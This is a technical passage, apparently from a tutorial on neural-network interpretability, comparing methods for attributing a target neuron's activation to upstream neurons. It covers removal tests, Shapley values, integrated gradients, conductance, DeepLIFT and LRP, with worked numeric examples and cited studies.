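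If no data are available, another option is to score weights using the whole paths that contain them, since the factors $s$ and $1/s$ cancel along any path through the rescaled neuron. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) applies this to pruning ResNet-18, an image network.

Weight times activation still describes the target's pre-activation, which isn't always what we want to explain. If $c$ were 3 instead of 1, the pre-activation would be −1.5 and the target would be off, but $a$ would still score 4. The product also measures only direct effects.

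### Removing one neuron at a time

The removal score is the target's actual activation minus its activation with one upstream neuron set to its baseline. Removing $a$ lowers the pre-activation from 2.5 to −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0, so $a$ scores 2.5 instead of the 4 it adds to the pre-activation. Removing $b$ lowers the activation to 1, so $b$ scores 1.5. Removing $c$ raises the activation to 4.5, so $c$ scores −2. The three scores add up to 2.0, so removal lacks the conservation property even in this small example.

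If the upstream neuron is in the layer just before the target, subtracting $w_i a_i$ from the target's pre-activation and applying the ReLU gives the target's activation without that neuron, so there is no need to rerun the network. Each neuron further back requires a separate run for every input. A target in the last layer of GPT-2 small would need 33,792 runs per input. These runs measure total effects, including any compensation by other neurons of the kind that McGrath and colleagues saw between layers.

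Over many inputs, almost every neuron has some average effect, so a researcher has to decide which effects are real. In 2024, Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues, in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, used a statistical test for this in image classifiers. Their procedure starts at the output for one class and works backwards:

1. Cut one neuron's connections to the neurons already selected in the next layer.
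2. Record the change in the network's output over many images of the class.
3. Keep the neuron if a t-test finds an average drop at the 5% significance level. An average rise marks a neuron that was hurting the prediction.
4. Repeat for the other neurons in the layer, then move back a layer.

Weakening the connections instead of cutting them made little difference. Over 1,000 runs with varying strengths, nearly all the selected neurons appeared every time. The experiments measured the network's output, so the resulting lists don't explain a target neuron's behaviour, but the same method could use the target's activation instead. The 5% significance level would then need to be stricter, because around 1,700 of the 33,792 candidates would pass by chance even if none had any effect.

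### Redundant and jointly necessary neurons

Removing neurons one at a time can give misleading scores when the effect of removing one depends on another. For example, suppose two neurons inhibit a target, $y = \max(0,\,1 - p - q)$, with $p = q = 1$. The target is off, and it stays off if either neuron is removed alone. Both neurons therefore score zero, although removing both would switch the target on. This could happen in InceptionV1. *Visualizing Weights* describes a black-and-white detector in that model whose connections, traced two layers back, effectively detect the absence of colour. On a colourful picture, several colour-sensitive neurons might each be enough to keep the detector off, so each would score zero when removed alone.

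Two neurons can also excite a target only when both are active, as in $y = \max(0,\,p + q - 1)$. With $p = q = 1$ again, the activation is 1, and removing either neuron brings it to 0. Each neuron therefore gets a score of 1, and the scores add up to 2, twice the activation.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the redundant arrangement an OR gate and the jointly necessary one an AND gate. In a third type, the ADDER gate, each input contributes independently. They point out that removal finds every input of an AND or ADDER gate but misses inputs of OR gates. The reverse test starts with every unit at its value from an altered input and restores one unit at a time. It finds every input of an OR or ADDER gate, since restoring one input of an OR gate is enough to produce the full effect, but it misses inputs of AND gates because restoring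 only one of them does nothing.

Comparing the two tests therefore shows which type of gate each connection belongs to. A connection that matters only under removal belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only under restoration belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters under both belongs to an ADDER gate. The extra computation is modest, since each unit takes two tests instead of one.

Chen and colleagues checked this sorting on GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary, John and the gift. They removed either one or two connections into the same unit, 30 times for each unit, and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

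- For AND gates, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two.
- For OR gates, removing one did very little.
- For ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more than removing one.

The inputs of an OR gate nearly always came from components with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while AND gates tended to combine different functions. The sorting requires both tests to select about the same number of connections. If removal selects many more, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections. The units were attention heads and MLP blocks, so the proportions of each type could differ for neurons. However, the theory's assumption that the receiving unit connects directly to the measured output always holds when that unit is the target.

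Testing neurons in sequence, and permanently removing each one that seems not to matter, doesn't solve the problem. If two neurons are redundant, the first one tested is removed and the second then looks essential, so the result depends on the order of testing. This matters particularly for rules, because "either $p$ or $q$" would come out as "$q$" if $p$ were tested first.

### Shapley values

Shapley values deal with this by averaging over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game fairly among its players. For a target neuron, start with every upstream neuron at its baseline, switch them to their actual values one after another, and credit each with the change it causes. Then repeat for every order and take the average:

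$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big].$$

Here $R$ runs over the $n!$ orders of the $n$ upstream neurons, $S_i(R)$ is the set of neurons that come before $i$ in that order, and $v(S)$ is the target's activation when only the neurons in $S$ have their actual values. The example has six orders:

| Order | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ | Credit to $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
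| $a$, $b$, $c$ | 3 | 1.5 | −2 |
| $a$, $c$, $b$ | 3 | 1.5 | −2 |
| $b$, $a$, $c$ | 4 | 0.5 | −2 |
| $b$, $c$, $a$ | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| $c$, $a$, $b$ | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| $c$, $b$, $a$ | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2.67 | 0.92 | −1.08 |

Every row adds up to 2.5 because the steps lead from the baseline to the actual activation, so the averages also add up to 2.5. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) uses this property to divide a network's performance among its neurons. Three more properties hold. Neurons that contribute equally in every combination get equal scores, a neuron that never changes anything gets zero, and the scores for the sum of two targets are the sums of the scores for each. Dixit and colleagues note that the Shapley value is the only scoring rule with all four properties.

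Shapley values give redundant neurons nonzero scores. The two inhibitors that scored zero under removal get −0.5 each, and the two jointly necessary neurons get 0.5 each instead of 1. But two independent neurons with equal effects would also split the credit evenly. Shapley values therefore can't show whether two neurons are redundant, jointly necessary or independent, so anyone who wants to write a rule still needs the removal and restoration tests.

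An average over orders also doesn't predict what would happen without a neuron, which removal measures directly. The inhibitor $c$ scores −1.08, but removing it on this input would raise the target by 2. Its score is smaller in magnitude because in half of the orders $c$ is added when the target is off or barely on, so there is little to inhibit.

The other difficulty is the amount of computation. In a layer of $N$ neurons, each neuron can join $2^{N-1}$ combinations of the others, and *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) describes exact computation as NP-hard. The usual solution is to sample some of the orders. Dixit and colleagues did this to score the 256 "experts" in the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Experts are large blocks, and the model uses only two per layer for each token. Sampling 1,000 orders took just under nine days on one A100 graphics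 processor. A single MLP layer of GPT-2 small has twelve times as many neurons as Mixtral has experts.

Sampling is much easier when all the candidates are in the layer just before the target. The activation for any combination is then a sum followed by a ReLU, so going through the neurons in one order requires only a running total. A thousand orders of 3,072 neurons take about three million additions, which a computer can do quickly. Sampling takes a lot of compute when the candidates lie several layers back and each combination needs a new run of the network.

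Approximations exist for those cases. The neural-repair work uses Deep SHAP, which passes credit back through the layers in a single backward pass, and other methods use gradients. These approximations also avoid running the network in the unusual states that exact Shapley values require. When a given neuron's turn comes in a random order, half of the other neurons are at their baseline on average, so the false signals that Li and Janson call spoofing could be worse with exact Shapley values than with a single removal.

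### Removing a set and checking what the target responds to

The scores so far concern the target's activation on given inputs. Cao and colleagues instead ask, in NeurFlow, whether a removal changes which images the target responds to. They crop a class's images into patches of several sizes and record the 50 patches that activate the target most, which they call its concept, $V_a$. Then they remove a set $S$ of neurons in the preceding layer, find the new top 50, $V_a^S$, and compute a loss:

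$$L(S,a)=\frac{|V_a^S\cap V_a|}{|V_a|}.$$

A loss of 1 means the same patches still rank highest, and 0 means none of them do. The *core concept neurons* are the set with the lowest loss, limited to 16 neurons in most of the experiments. Because the neurons are removed together, two redundant ones can both be included in the set.

The measure can miss large effects and exaggerate small ones. If removing a neuron halved the target's activation on every patch, the ranking would stay the same and the loss would be 1, as if the neuron had no effect. If the patches around fiftieth place are nearly tied, a slight change in activation could move several of them into or out of the top fifty. The measure is better suited to studying what a neuron detects than how strongly it fires.

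There are too many sets of 16 neurons to try them all, so Cao and colleagues rank the neurons by integrated gradients and take the top 16. They compared this choice with the 16 neurons that have the largest L2 weights to the target, using 100 target neurons from ten convolutional layers. The neurons chosen by integrated gradients gave a better loss on average, by 0.082 in ResNet50 and 0.013 in GoogLeNet.

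With 50 patches, a difference of 0.082 is about four more patches displaced per target, and 0.013 is less than one. Cao and colleagues give no measure of spread for these averages, so the GoogLeNet difference may not mean much. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the network on which the circuits researchers relied on L2 weights. For adjacent layers in that network, the L2 ranking looks nearly as good as the gradient scores. The gradient scores also work between layers that aren't adjacent, where there are no direct weights for the L2 ranking to use.

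### Why a small set that reproduces the response can be the wrong one

Removal can also be used without scores, by searching for the smallest set of neurons that preserves the target's activation when all the others are set to zero. Researchers had used this pruning approach to find the "critical pathway" for an input. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) showed that such a pathway need not contain the neurons that carried the information. The argument applies directly to target neurons, since the paper defines the response as a single number that could be a hidden neuron's activation.

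Neurons that were silent on the original input cause the trouble. Suppose an upstream neuron computes $d = \max(0,\,2 - e)$ and $e$ is 3, so $d$ is 0. Removing $e$ raises $d$ to 2. If the target needs about that much input, the search can discard the neurons that originally supplied it and keep $d$ instead. The target's response is then right even though $d$ contributed nothing to it on the original input.

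To show how far this can go, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a search that always removes the least important neuron that is still active, so that silent neurons can become active. They ran it on the image classifier VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures, keeping 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the neurons it kept had originally been silent. The search was designed to fail, so this shows only that such a result is possible. A published method called distillation guided routing is a fairer test. When it started with every neuron fully on, about 8% of the neurons it kept had originally been silent. When it started from random values, its results were much further from the original activity.

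They also generated images to excite the most important neuron in each pathway's last convolutional layer. For a picture of a bird, the neuron in the pathway selected by contribution responded to the bird's eye. In most of the pruned pathways, the neuron responded to features unrelated to the picture.

To fix this, they selected neurons by their contribution in the intact network, using gradient approximations to removal and Shapley values. With a baseline of zero, a silent neuron scores exactly zero and can't be selected. Later work gives this approach some indirect support. Cao and colleagues traced core concept neurons back from a class output, one target at a time, and compared them with the neurons that Khakzar and colleagues' approximation to removal selects directly for the output. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the agreement was 0.72 in ResNet50 and 0.79 in GoogLeNet. But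 both methods use gradients, so they might share some errors.

Giving silent neurons a score of zero can overlook the effect of missing inhibition. If an inhibitor is usually active but silent on one picture, its silence may be the reason the target fires there, and only a baseline such as the average would give it credit. A pruned set also needs a check on where its activity comes from, which can be done by running the original input through the intact network and comparing each selected neuron's activation there with its activation after pruning. If a neuron was at or near zero before pruning and is strongly active afterwards, the pruning caused its activity. Current language models use smooth activation functions that rarely give an exact zero, so for them the size of the change is more useful than a strict test for silence.

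## Scoring upstream neurons with integrated gradients and conductance

Removing upstream neurons one at a time can take tens of thousands of network runs for a single target. Gradients can score all of them at once. The gradient of the target with respect to an upstream neuron is the rate at which the target's activation changes as the upstream neuron's activation changes, when the layers in between are allowed to change too. Standard software computes this rate for every upstream neuron in one backward pass from the target back through the earlier layers.

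### Gradient times activation

The simplest gradient score multiplies the gradient by the upstream neuron's activation, or by the difference between that activation and its baseline. The example neuron is on, so its gradients are its weights, 1, 3 and −2, and the scores are 4, 1.5 and −2. These equal weight times activation, but gradients also work between layers that aren't adjacent.

The scores add up to 3.5, although the target only rises from 0 to 2.5. The gradient describes how the target behaves near the actual input, and multiplying it by the full activation assumes the same slope all the way back to the baseline. This assumption can cause large errors when the target has a threshold. In an example adapted from Dhamdhere and colleagues, the target is $\max(0, u-1)$ and the upstream activation is $u = 1.01$. The target's activation is 0.01 but its gradient is 1, so $u$ scores 1.01,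 about a hundred times the target's activation.

Saturation causes the opposite error. Suppose the target follows $u$ up to 1 and then levels off, so that its activation is $\min(u, 1)$. At $u = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, although only $u$ raised the target. A ReLU network can produce this shape when $u$ switches off an inhibitor between it and the target. The two redundant inhibitors from the previous section also score zero, because together they push the target so far below its threshold that its gradients are zero.

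### Integrated gradients

*Integrated gradients* avoids both errors by averaging the gradient over the whole way from the baseline to the actual input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced it to attribute a network's output to its inputs. For a target neuron, the upstream layer takes the place of the input and the target takes the place of the output. If $h$ is the list of upstream activations, $h'$ the list of baseline values and $t$ the target's activation as a function of that layer, the score of upstream neuron $i$ is

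$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(h_i-h_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial t}{\partial h_i}\big(h'+\alpha(h-h')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the activations of the whole layer move in a straight line from their baseline to their actual values. The integral is the average gradient along that line.

In the example, with a baseline of zero, the target's pre-activation at point $\alpha$ is $3.5\alpha - 1$. This is positive once $\alpha$ passes 2/7, so the ReLU is active for 5/7 of the path. The gradients are zero before that point and equal to the weights after it. The scores are therefore:

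- $a$: 4 × 1 × 5/7 = 20/7, or about 2.86
- $b$: 0.5 × 3 × 5/7 = 15/14, or about 1.07
- $c$: 1 × (−2) × 5/7 = −10/7, or about −1.43

They add up to 2.5, as conservation requires. The proof is short. By the chain rule, the target changes along the path at the rate

$$\frac{dt}{d\alpha}=\sum_i (h_i-h_i')\frac{\partial t}{\partial h_i},$$

and integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $t(h)-t(h')$ on the left and the sum of the scores on the right.

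The method also corrects the two failures above. The saturated target has a gradient of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so $u = 2$ scores 1, the target's full rise. In the threshold example, $u$ scores 0.01. The two redundant inhibitors score −0.5 each, the same as their Shapley values.

Conservation covers only the influence that passes through the scored layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries much of the target's input around any one layer of MLP neurons. If everything outside that layer stays at its actual value, the scores add up to the change caused by changing that layer's activations alone, which may be a small part of what drives the target.

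When the upstream layer feeds the target directly, the integral has an exact solution. The target's activation is then $f(z)$, where $z$ is its pre-activation and $f$ its activation function, and

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=w_i(h_i-h_i')\,\frac{f(z)-f(z')}{z-z'},$$

with $z'$ the pre-activation at the baseline. In the example the fraction is 2.5/3.5, or 5/7 again. It is the same for every upstream neuron, so on a single input integrated gradients ranks neurons in the adjacent layer just as weight times change in activation does. It adds more when there are layers in between, or when the target is a gated neuron, whose activation depends on two sums.

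### How far the axioms settle the matter

The usual argument for integrated gradients is that it satisfies a list of reasonable requirements, or axioms. Four of them are the properties already listed for Shapley values: conservation, *symmetry* (interchangeable neurons score the same), *dummy* (a neuron that never matters scores zero) and *linearity* (scores for a sum of targets add up). The other two are:

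- *Sensitivity*: if only one upstream neuron differs from its baseline and the target changes, that neuron's score isn't zero.
- *Implementation invariance*: the scores depend only on the function from the upstream layer to the target, and not on how the layers in between compute it.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that the rival methods DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) lack the last property. Integrated gradients scores also stay the same when an upstream neuron is rescaled and its outgoing weights and baseline are adjusted to match, although this change can reorder a ranking by weight.

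Other methods satisfy these axioms too. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, satisfy four of them (conservation, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance). In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed that this claim is false for the paths Sundararajan and colleagues meant, along which no variable ever reverses direction. The claim relied on a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, which assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost. Neural networks break that assumption because an inhibitory neuron lowers its target's activation. The claim becomes true if we add an axiom that no neuron may get a negative score when moving the upstream neurons towards their actual values never lowers the target's activation.

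We still have to choose a path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that the proofs singling out the straight line all fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a forum post on attribution between hidden layers, argues for the straight line differently. If we rotate the layer's coordinates so that the activation vector lies along one axis, that axis should get all the credit, and only the straight line guarantees this. The post justifies this requirement on the grounds that hidden layers have no obvious privileged basis. That is true of the residual stream but probably not of MLP activations, so the requirement is less compelling for them. For raw neurons, the straight line seems a sensible convention that the axioms allow but don't require.

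### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues' conductance, from 2018, uses a path that starts from the network's inputs. With $x_k$ for an input feature such as a pixel and $x_k'$ for its baseline, integrated gradients scores each feature using $\partial t/\partial x_k$. The chain rule splits this gradient among the neurons of any layer in between:

$$\frac{\partial t}{\partial x_k}=\sum_j\frac{\partial t}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_k}.$$

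Each term is the part of the influence that flows through hidden neuron $j$. Keeping only that neuron's term and adding up over all input features gives its conductance:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j=\sum_k (x_k-x_k')\int_0^1\frac{\partial t}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha .$$

In Dhamdhere and colleagues' work, $t$ was the network's score for a label. The derivation requires only that $t$ be a single number the network computes from the hidden layer, so $t can instead be the activation of a target neuron. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) similarly applies integrated gradients to a single attention weight inside a model, dividing it among the components that contribute to it.

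Shrikumar and colleagues simplified the formula. Moving the sum inside the integral leaves $\sum_k (x_k-x_k')\,\partial h_j/\partial x_k$, which by the chain rule is the rate at which neuron $j$'s activation changes along the path. So

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial t}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

This is integrated gradients on the hidden layer, along the path that the layer follows as the input moves from its baseline to its actual value. To compute it:

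1. Choose a number of evenly spaced inputs between the baseline and the actual input.
2. Run the network on each one and record neuron $j$'s activation and the gradient of the target with respect to it.
3. Multiply each gradient by the change in the activation since the previous step, and add up the products.

The hidden layer's path is usually curved, because its neurons switch on at different points. Suppose the example's upstream neurons all depend on one input $x$, which rises from 0 to 1, with $a = 4x$, $b = \max(0, x-0.5)$ and $c = x$. At $x = 1$ they reach their usual values of 4, 0.5 and 1. The target switches on at $x = 0.5$, when $a$ has already risen halfway and $b$ hasn't started to rise. Only changes after that point count, so the conductances are 2 for $a$, 1.5 for $b$ and −1 for $c$. They also add up to 2.5, but $b$ gets more credit than on the straight line because it rises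 only while the target is on.

Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the curve necessary if scores at different layers are to agree. In their example, $h_1 = x_1^2$, $h_2 = x_2$ and the target is $\sqrt{h_1}\,h_2$, which equals $x_1x_2$. With both inputs going from 0 to 1, integrated gradients gives each input 1/2. Each hidden neuron depends on just one input, so each should also get 1/2, and with conductance it does. A straight line through the hidden layer gives 1/3 to $h_1$ and 2/3 to $h_2$. (The published paper gives 2/3 for $h_1$, apparently because of a missing factor of 1/2.)

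Lundstrom and colleagues point out that a hidden neuron's activation may rise and fall along a curved path, so a neuron with the same activation at both ends can still get a nonzero conductance. On a straight path, it would score zero.

Conductance can also measure the influence of one part of the input if the sum over $k$ includes only that part. Lundstrom and colleagues tried this on a picture with two traffic lights, ranking the neurons in one layer by how much they contributed to the network's output for the region around the right-hand light. When they removed the top 1%, the attribution map shifted to the left-hand light and the network's confidence stayed the same. With a car-detecting neuron as the target, the same calculation could show which upstream neurons transmit the influence of the wheels.

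Integrating along a straight line between upstream activations is easier when the baselines are set for the upstream neurons, such as their average activations. Conductance is better suited to comparing two inputs. The network does produce the intermediate activations that conductance uses, though from unusual inputs such as a photograph faded halfway to black.

### Moving the neurons together or one at a time

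Both methods move all the upstream neurons at once. A similar-looking formula integrates the gradient for one neuron over that neuron's range while holding the others at their actual values. This instead gives the removal score, which is the target's actual activation minus its activation with that neuron at baseline.

Arora and colleagues describe several variants that researchers now use on language models. The formula they print for their own scores moves one neuron at a time. However, they used only 10 backward passes, far too few to move thousands of neurons separately, so the calculation itself probably moved many together. Another variant follows the input path but averages a neuron's gradient first and then multiplies by the neuron's total change. This is close to conductance if the neuron changes at a steady rate, and otherwise it loses conservation. For the example neuron, with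 the input $x$ from above where a path needs one, the scores are:

| Score | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 4 | 1.5 | −2 | 3.5 |
| Integrated gradients, all moved together | 2.86 | 1.07 | −1.43 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients, one at a time | 2.5 | 1.5 | −2 | 2.0 |
| Conductance | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Average gradient times total change | 2 | 0.75 | −1 | 1.75 |

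Since papers call several of these "integrated gradients", the name alone doesn't tell a reader which calculation produced a score.

### What Captum's neuron conductance returns

The `NeuronConductance` function in the Captum software library can also cause confusion, because it scores input features rather than upstream neurons. The user picks one hidden neuron, and the function returns, for each input feature, the part of that feature's influence on the network's output that flows through the chosen neuron. According to the documentation, the result has the same shape as the input. In the documentation's example, both the input image and the result contain 3 × 32 × 32 numbers, although the layer containing the neuron has 12 × 32 × 32 units.

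To score upstream neurons, a researcher needs to apply one of Captum's layer methods to the upstream layer of a model modified to output the target neuron's activation. The researcher can check that the result has one entry for each neuron in the upstream layer. The baseline also needs attention, because `NeuronConductance` defaults to zero for every input feature.

### Early tests on network outputs

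The first experiments with conductance measured influence on a network's output. In the 2018 version of their paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed high-scoring filters one at a time from an Inception network on 100 images, and compared the drop in the top label's score with the score each method gave the filter. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone. They warned that the test favours gradient times activation, because removing one filter is much like taking a gradient. On average, removing 3.7 filters was enough to change the network's prediction.

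The version published in 2019 used a different test. The researchers picked the highest-scoring filters for each of five labels and trained a simple classifier on those filters alone. With five filters, the classifier's accuracy over four sets of labels was 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation. With 20 filters, it was 88% and 84%. This shows that high-conductance filters carry information about the label, but it doesn't show that the network relies on them.

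Shrikumar and colleagues tested whether scores predict the effect of removing many neurons together. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they set the 10% of neurons furthest from their baselines back to baseline values, and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was about 255 for both conductance and gradient times difference from baseline, and 146 for DeepLIFT. Going from 10 integration steps to 100 made no difference to conductance, so the error didn't come from the numerical integration. Conservation doesn't prevent such errors, because it only guarantees the total for the whole layer.

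Lundstrom and colleagues removed neurons from the image classifier ResNet-152 in order of average conductance. In a convolutional layer, removing the highest-scoring neurons first quickly destroyed the network's accuracy. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference, and they attributed this to importance being evenly spread in that layer.

### NeurFlow's comparison on target neurons

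Cao and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because NeurFlow scores the influence of one neuron on another. For each of the 50 image patches that most excite the target neuron, they compute integrated gradients from a baseline of zero in 50 steps. They sum the results over positions and patches, then rank upstream neurons by the absolute value of the total.

To check these scores, they drew 500 random sets of upstream neurons for each of ten targets, removed each set, and measured how many of the target's top patches changed. They correlated this knockout effect with the sum of the set's absolute scores. For single neurons, the correlation was above 0.6 at every layer of ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, and nearly perfect at several layers of ResNet50. It weakened as the sets grew towards 50 neurons. Some weakening is expected, because adding absolute scores treats an excitatory neuron and an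 inhibitory one as reinforcing each other, when removing both might leave the target almost unchanged.

They ran the same test with six other methods, over the last ten layers of each network:

- Saliency, which uses the plain gradient
- Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back
- SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the input
- Gradient SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients at random points
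- LRP
- Knockoff, a statistical method that compares each neuron with a synthetic stand-in

Integrated gradients had the highest correlations, Gradient SHAP was about equal, and Knockoff did poorly. In a timing test on 50 images across all the layers of GoogLeNet, integrated gradients was faster than SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP. Cao and colleagues ran all the methods on a CPU because the Knockoff software doesn't support GPUs, so the times are a poor guide to speed on the usual hardware.

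These results support using integrated gradients to identify what a target neuron in an image network detects, but the comparison omits gradient times activation, which is the most similar alternative and requires the least compute.

### Numerical error

For neurons outside the adjacent layer, a computer has to approximate the integral with a limited number of steps. In the example, if the gradient is evaluated at the end of each of 10 equal steps, the target is on for 8/10 of them instead of the correct 5/7, and the scores add up to 2.8. With 50 steps, they add up to 2.52. With one step, the method is the same as gradient times activation, and they add up to 3.5.

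Conservation provides a check on the scores. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, on a straight path, the gap between the sum of the approximate scores and the target's actual change equals the error in the numerical integral. A large gap means the integral needs more steps, but a small gap is weaker evidence that the individual scores are accurate, since their errors can cancel. The check can also miss coding mistakes. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns that a model running with the wrong kind of attention would still pass. In that work, 1,000 steps kept the gap below 0.8% of the total change in every case.

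Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300 steps, but some recent work on language models uses 10 or fewer. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), the main result, a difference in similarity between attributions, was between 0.06 and 0.10 with one to three steps and between 0.26 and 0.31 with four to seven. Stopping at three would have led to a much weaker conclusion. Repeating the calculation with twice as many steps is a simple way to check whether there were too few.

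More integration steps don't always help. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Mixtral, the router, which picks the experts for each token, can suddenly change its selection along the path. The target's value may then jump, and gradients don't capture that jump. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) found that integrated gradients did not satisfy conservation on such a model, and that holding the router's selection fixed reduced the gap. However, the scores then exclude an upstream neuron's effect on which experts run.

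Conductance has a further source of error because it also estimates how fast each hidden neuron changes from one step to the next. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) describes this error for another method with curved paths and notes that it vanishes as the steps get smaller.

### Baselines and cost

The difficulties of choosing a baseline all apply to integrated gradients, including the failure of a zero baseline to credit missing inhibition. Using average activations as the baseline creates another problem. According to Apollo Research, a layer's average activation generally differs from what the layer would compute from the previous layer's average, so scores at successive layers refer to different starting points. One remedy is to average the scores over many baselines. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the averaged scores add up to the target's activation minus its average activation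 over the baselines.

Scores also have to be combined across many inputs. Apollo Research found that positive and negative scores could cancel, so it used the root mean square (the square root of the average squared score). This loses the signs, and conservation no longer holds. Cao and colleagues keep the signs when they sum over patches, so scores can cancel if an upstream neuron excites the target on some patches and inhibits it on others.

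One commenter on Apollo Research's post rejected conservation as a goal and saw no reason to care about the gradient near the baseline. The post's author replied that without some such constraint, scores hardly count as attributions. The disagreement partly reflects different uses. Scores need to add up when they are used to divide responsibility for the target's activation among many neurons, but not when the aim is to find out what would happen without a particular neuron, which can be measured by removing it.

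Testing one upstream neuron by removing it takes a single run, which is less compute than integrating, but integrating takes less when there are many candidates. For a target in the last layer of GPT-2 small, conductance with 50 steps scores the neurons at every earlier layer in 50 forward and backward passes per input, while removal takes 33,792 runs. Scores from different layers can't simply be added, because influence that passes through several layers counts once in each. Each new target also needs its own backward passes, so mapping a whole network this way is slow. Arora and colleagues describe integrated gradients as noisy and computationally demanding in deep models. In almost all their tests, they got better circuits from RelP, a form of relevance propagation that needs only one backward pass.

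## Scoring by relevance propagation, and separating direct from indirect effects

RelP needs only one backward pass because it replaces the slope of each nonlinear step with a ratio chosen to divide the step's whole output among its inputs. Integrated gradients instead averages the slopes over many passes.

### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with a reference value, or baseline. These values come from running the network on a reference input. The upstream neurons' scores must add up to the difference between the target's activation and its reference value, which is the conservation property. The target can be any neuron, so the definition covers upstream attribution unchanged.

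DeepLIFT passes *multipliers* backwards where an ordinary pass would send gradients. Across a connection, the multiplier is the weight. Across an activation function $f$, the *rescale rule* sets it to

$$m=\frac{f(z)-f(z')}{z-z'},$$

where $z$ is the pre-activation and $z'$ its reference value. An upstream neuron's score is its multiplier times its difference from reference. For the example neuron with a baseline of zero, the multiplier across the ReLU is again 5/7, so the scores equal the integrated gradients scores of 2.86 for $a$, 1.07 for $b$ and −1.43 for $c$.

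The two methods always agree in this way for a simple neuron and the layer just before it. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods (2021)* proves that the rescale rule amounts to integrated gradients applied one layer at a time. The results can differ over several layers because the average of a product of slopes isn't the product of their averages. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) found that DeepLIFT was usually still a good approximation to integrated gradients, except in networks that multiply activations together. In those networks, the version they studied did not satisfy conservation.

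The rescale rule can also assign zero contribution to a neuron that the target depends on. Suppose the target is the smaller of two activations, $p = 3$ and $q = 2$, which a ReLU network can compute as $p-\max(0,\,p-q)$. With a baseline of zero, the rule assigns a contribution of 2 to $q$ and 0 to $p$, although setting either activation to 0 would make the target 0. Integrated gradients gives the same result, while Shapley values assign 1 to each neuron. DeepLIFT has a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately to get closer to the Shapley values.

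Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the target's activation and calls it *relevance*. Each neuron $j$ then divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{w_{ji}\,a_i}{\sum_{k}w_{jk}\,a_k+b_j}\,R_j .$$

In practice, a small extra constant keeps the denominator away from zero. In the example, the denominator and the target's relevance are both 2.5, so $a$ receives 4, $b$ receives 1.5 and $c$ receives −2. These scores equal gradient times activation. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, proved that this equality holds throughout a ReLU network, because the activations of the intermediate neurons cancel out.

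Basic LRP therefore adds nothing new in a ReLU network. Ancona and colleagues explain that LRP uses the ratio $f(z)/z$ where a gradient uses the slope of $f$, and for ReLU both are 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. In a language model, LRP and the gradient differ because of smooth activation functions, normalisation, attention and gated neurons. The ratio can become extremely large near $z = 0$ if $f(0)$ isn't zero, as with the sigmoid function. Swish avoids this problem because its ratio always lies between 0 and 1.

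### How RelP computes its scores

RelP is a modification of *attribution patching*, which in turn approximates *activation patching*. Activation patching is the removal test with a counterfactual input as the baseline. Attribution patching estimates its result for every unit at once by multiplying the unit's change in activation by its gradient:

$$\mathrm{score}_i=(h_i-h_i')\,\frac{\partial t}{\partial h_i}.$$

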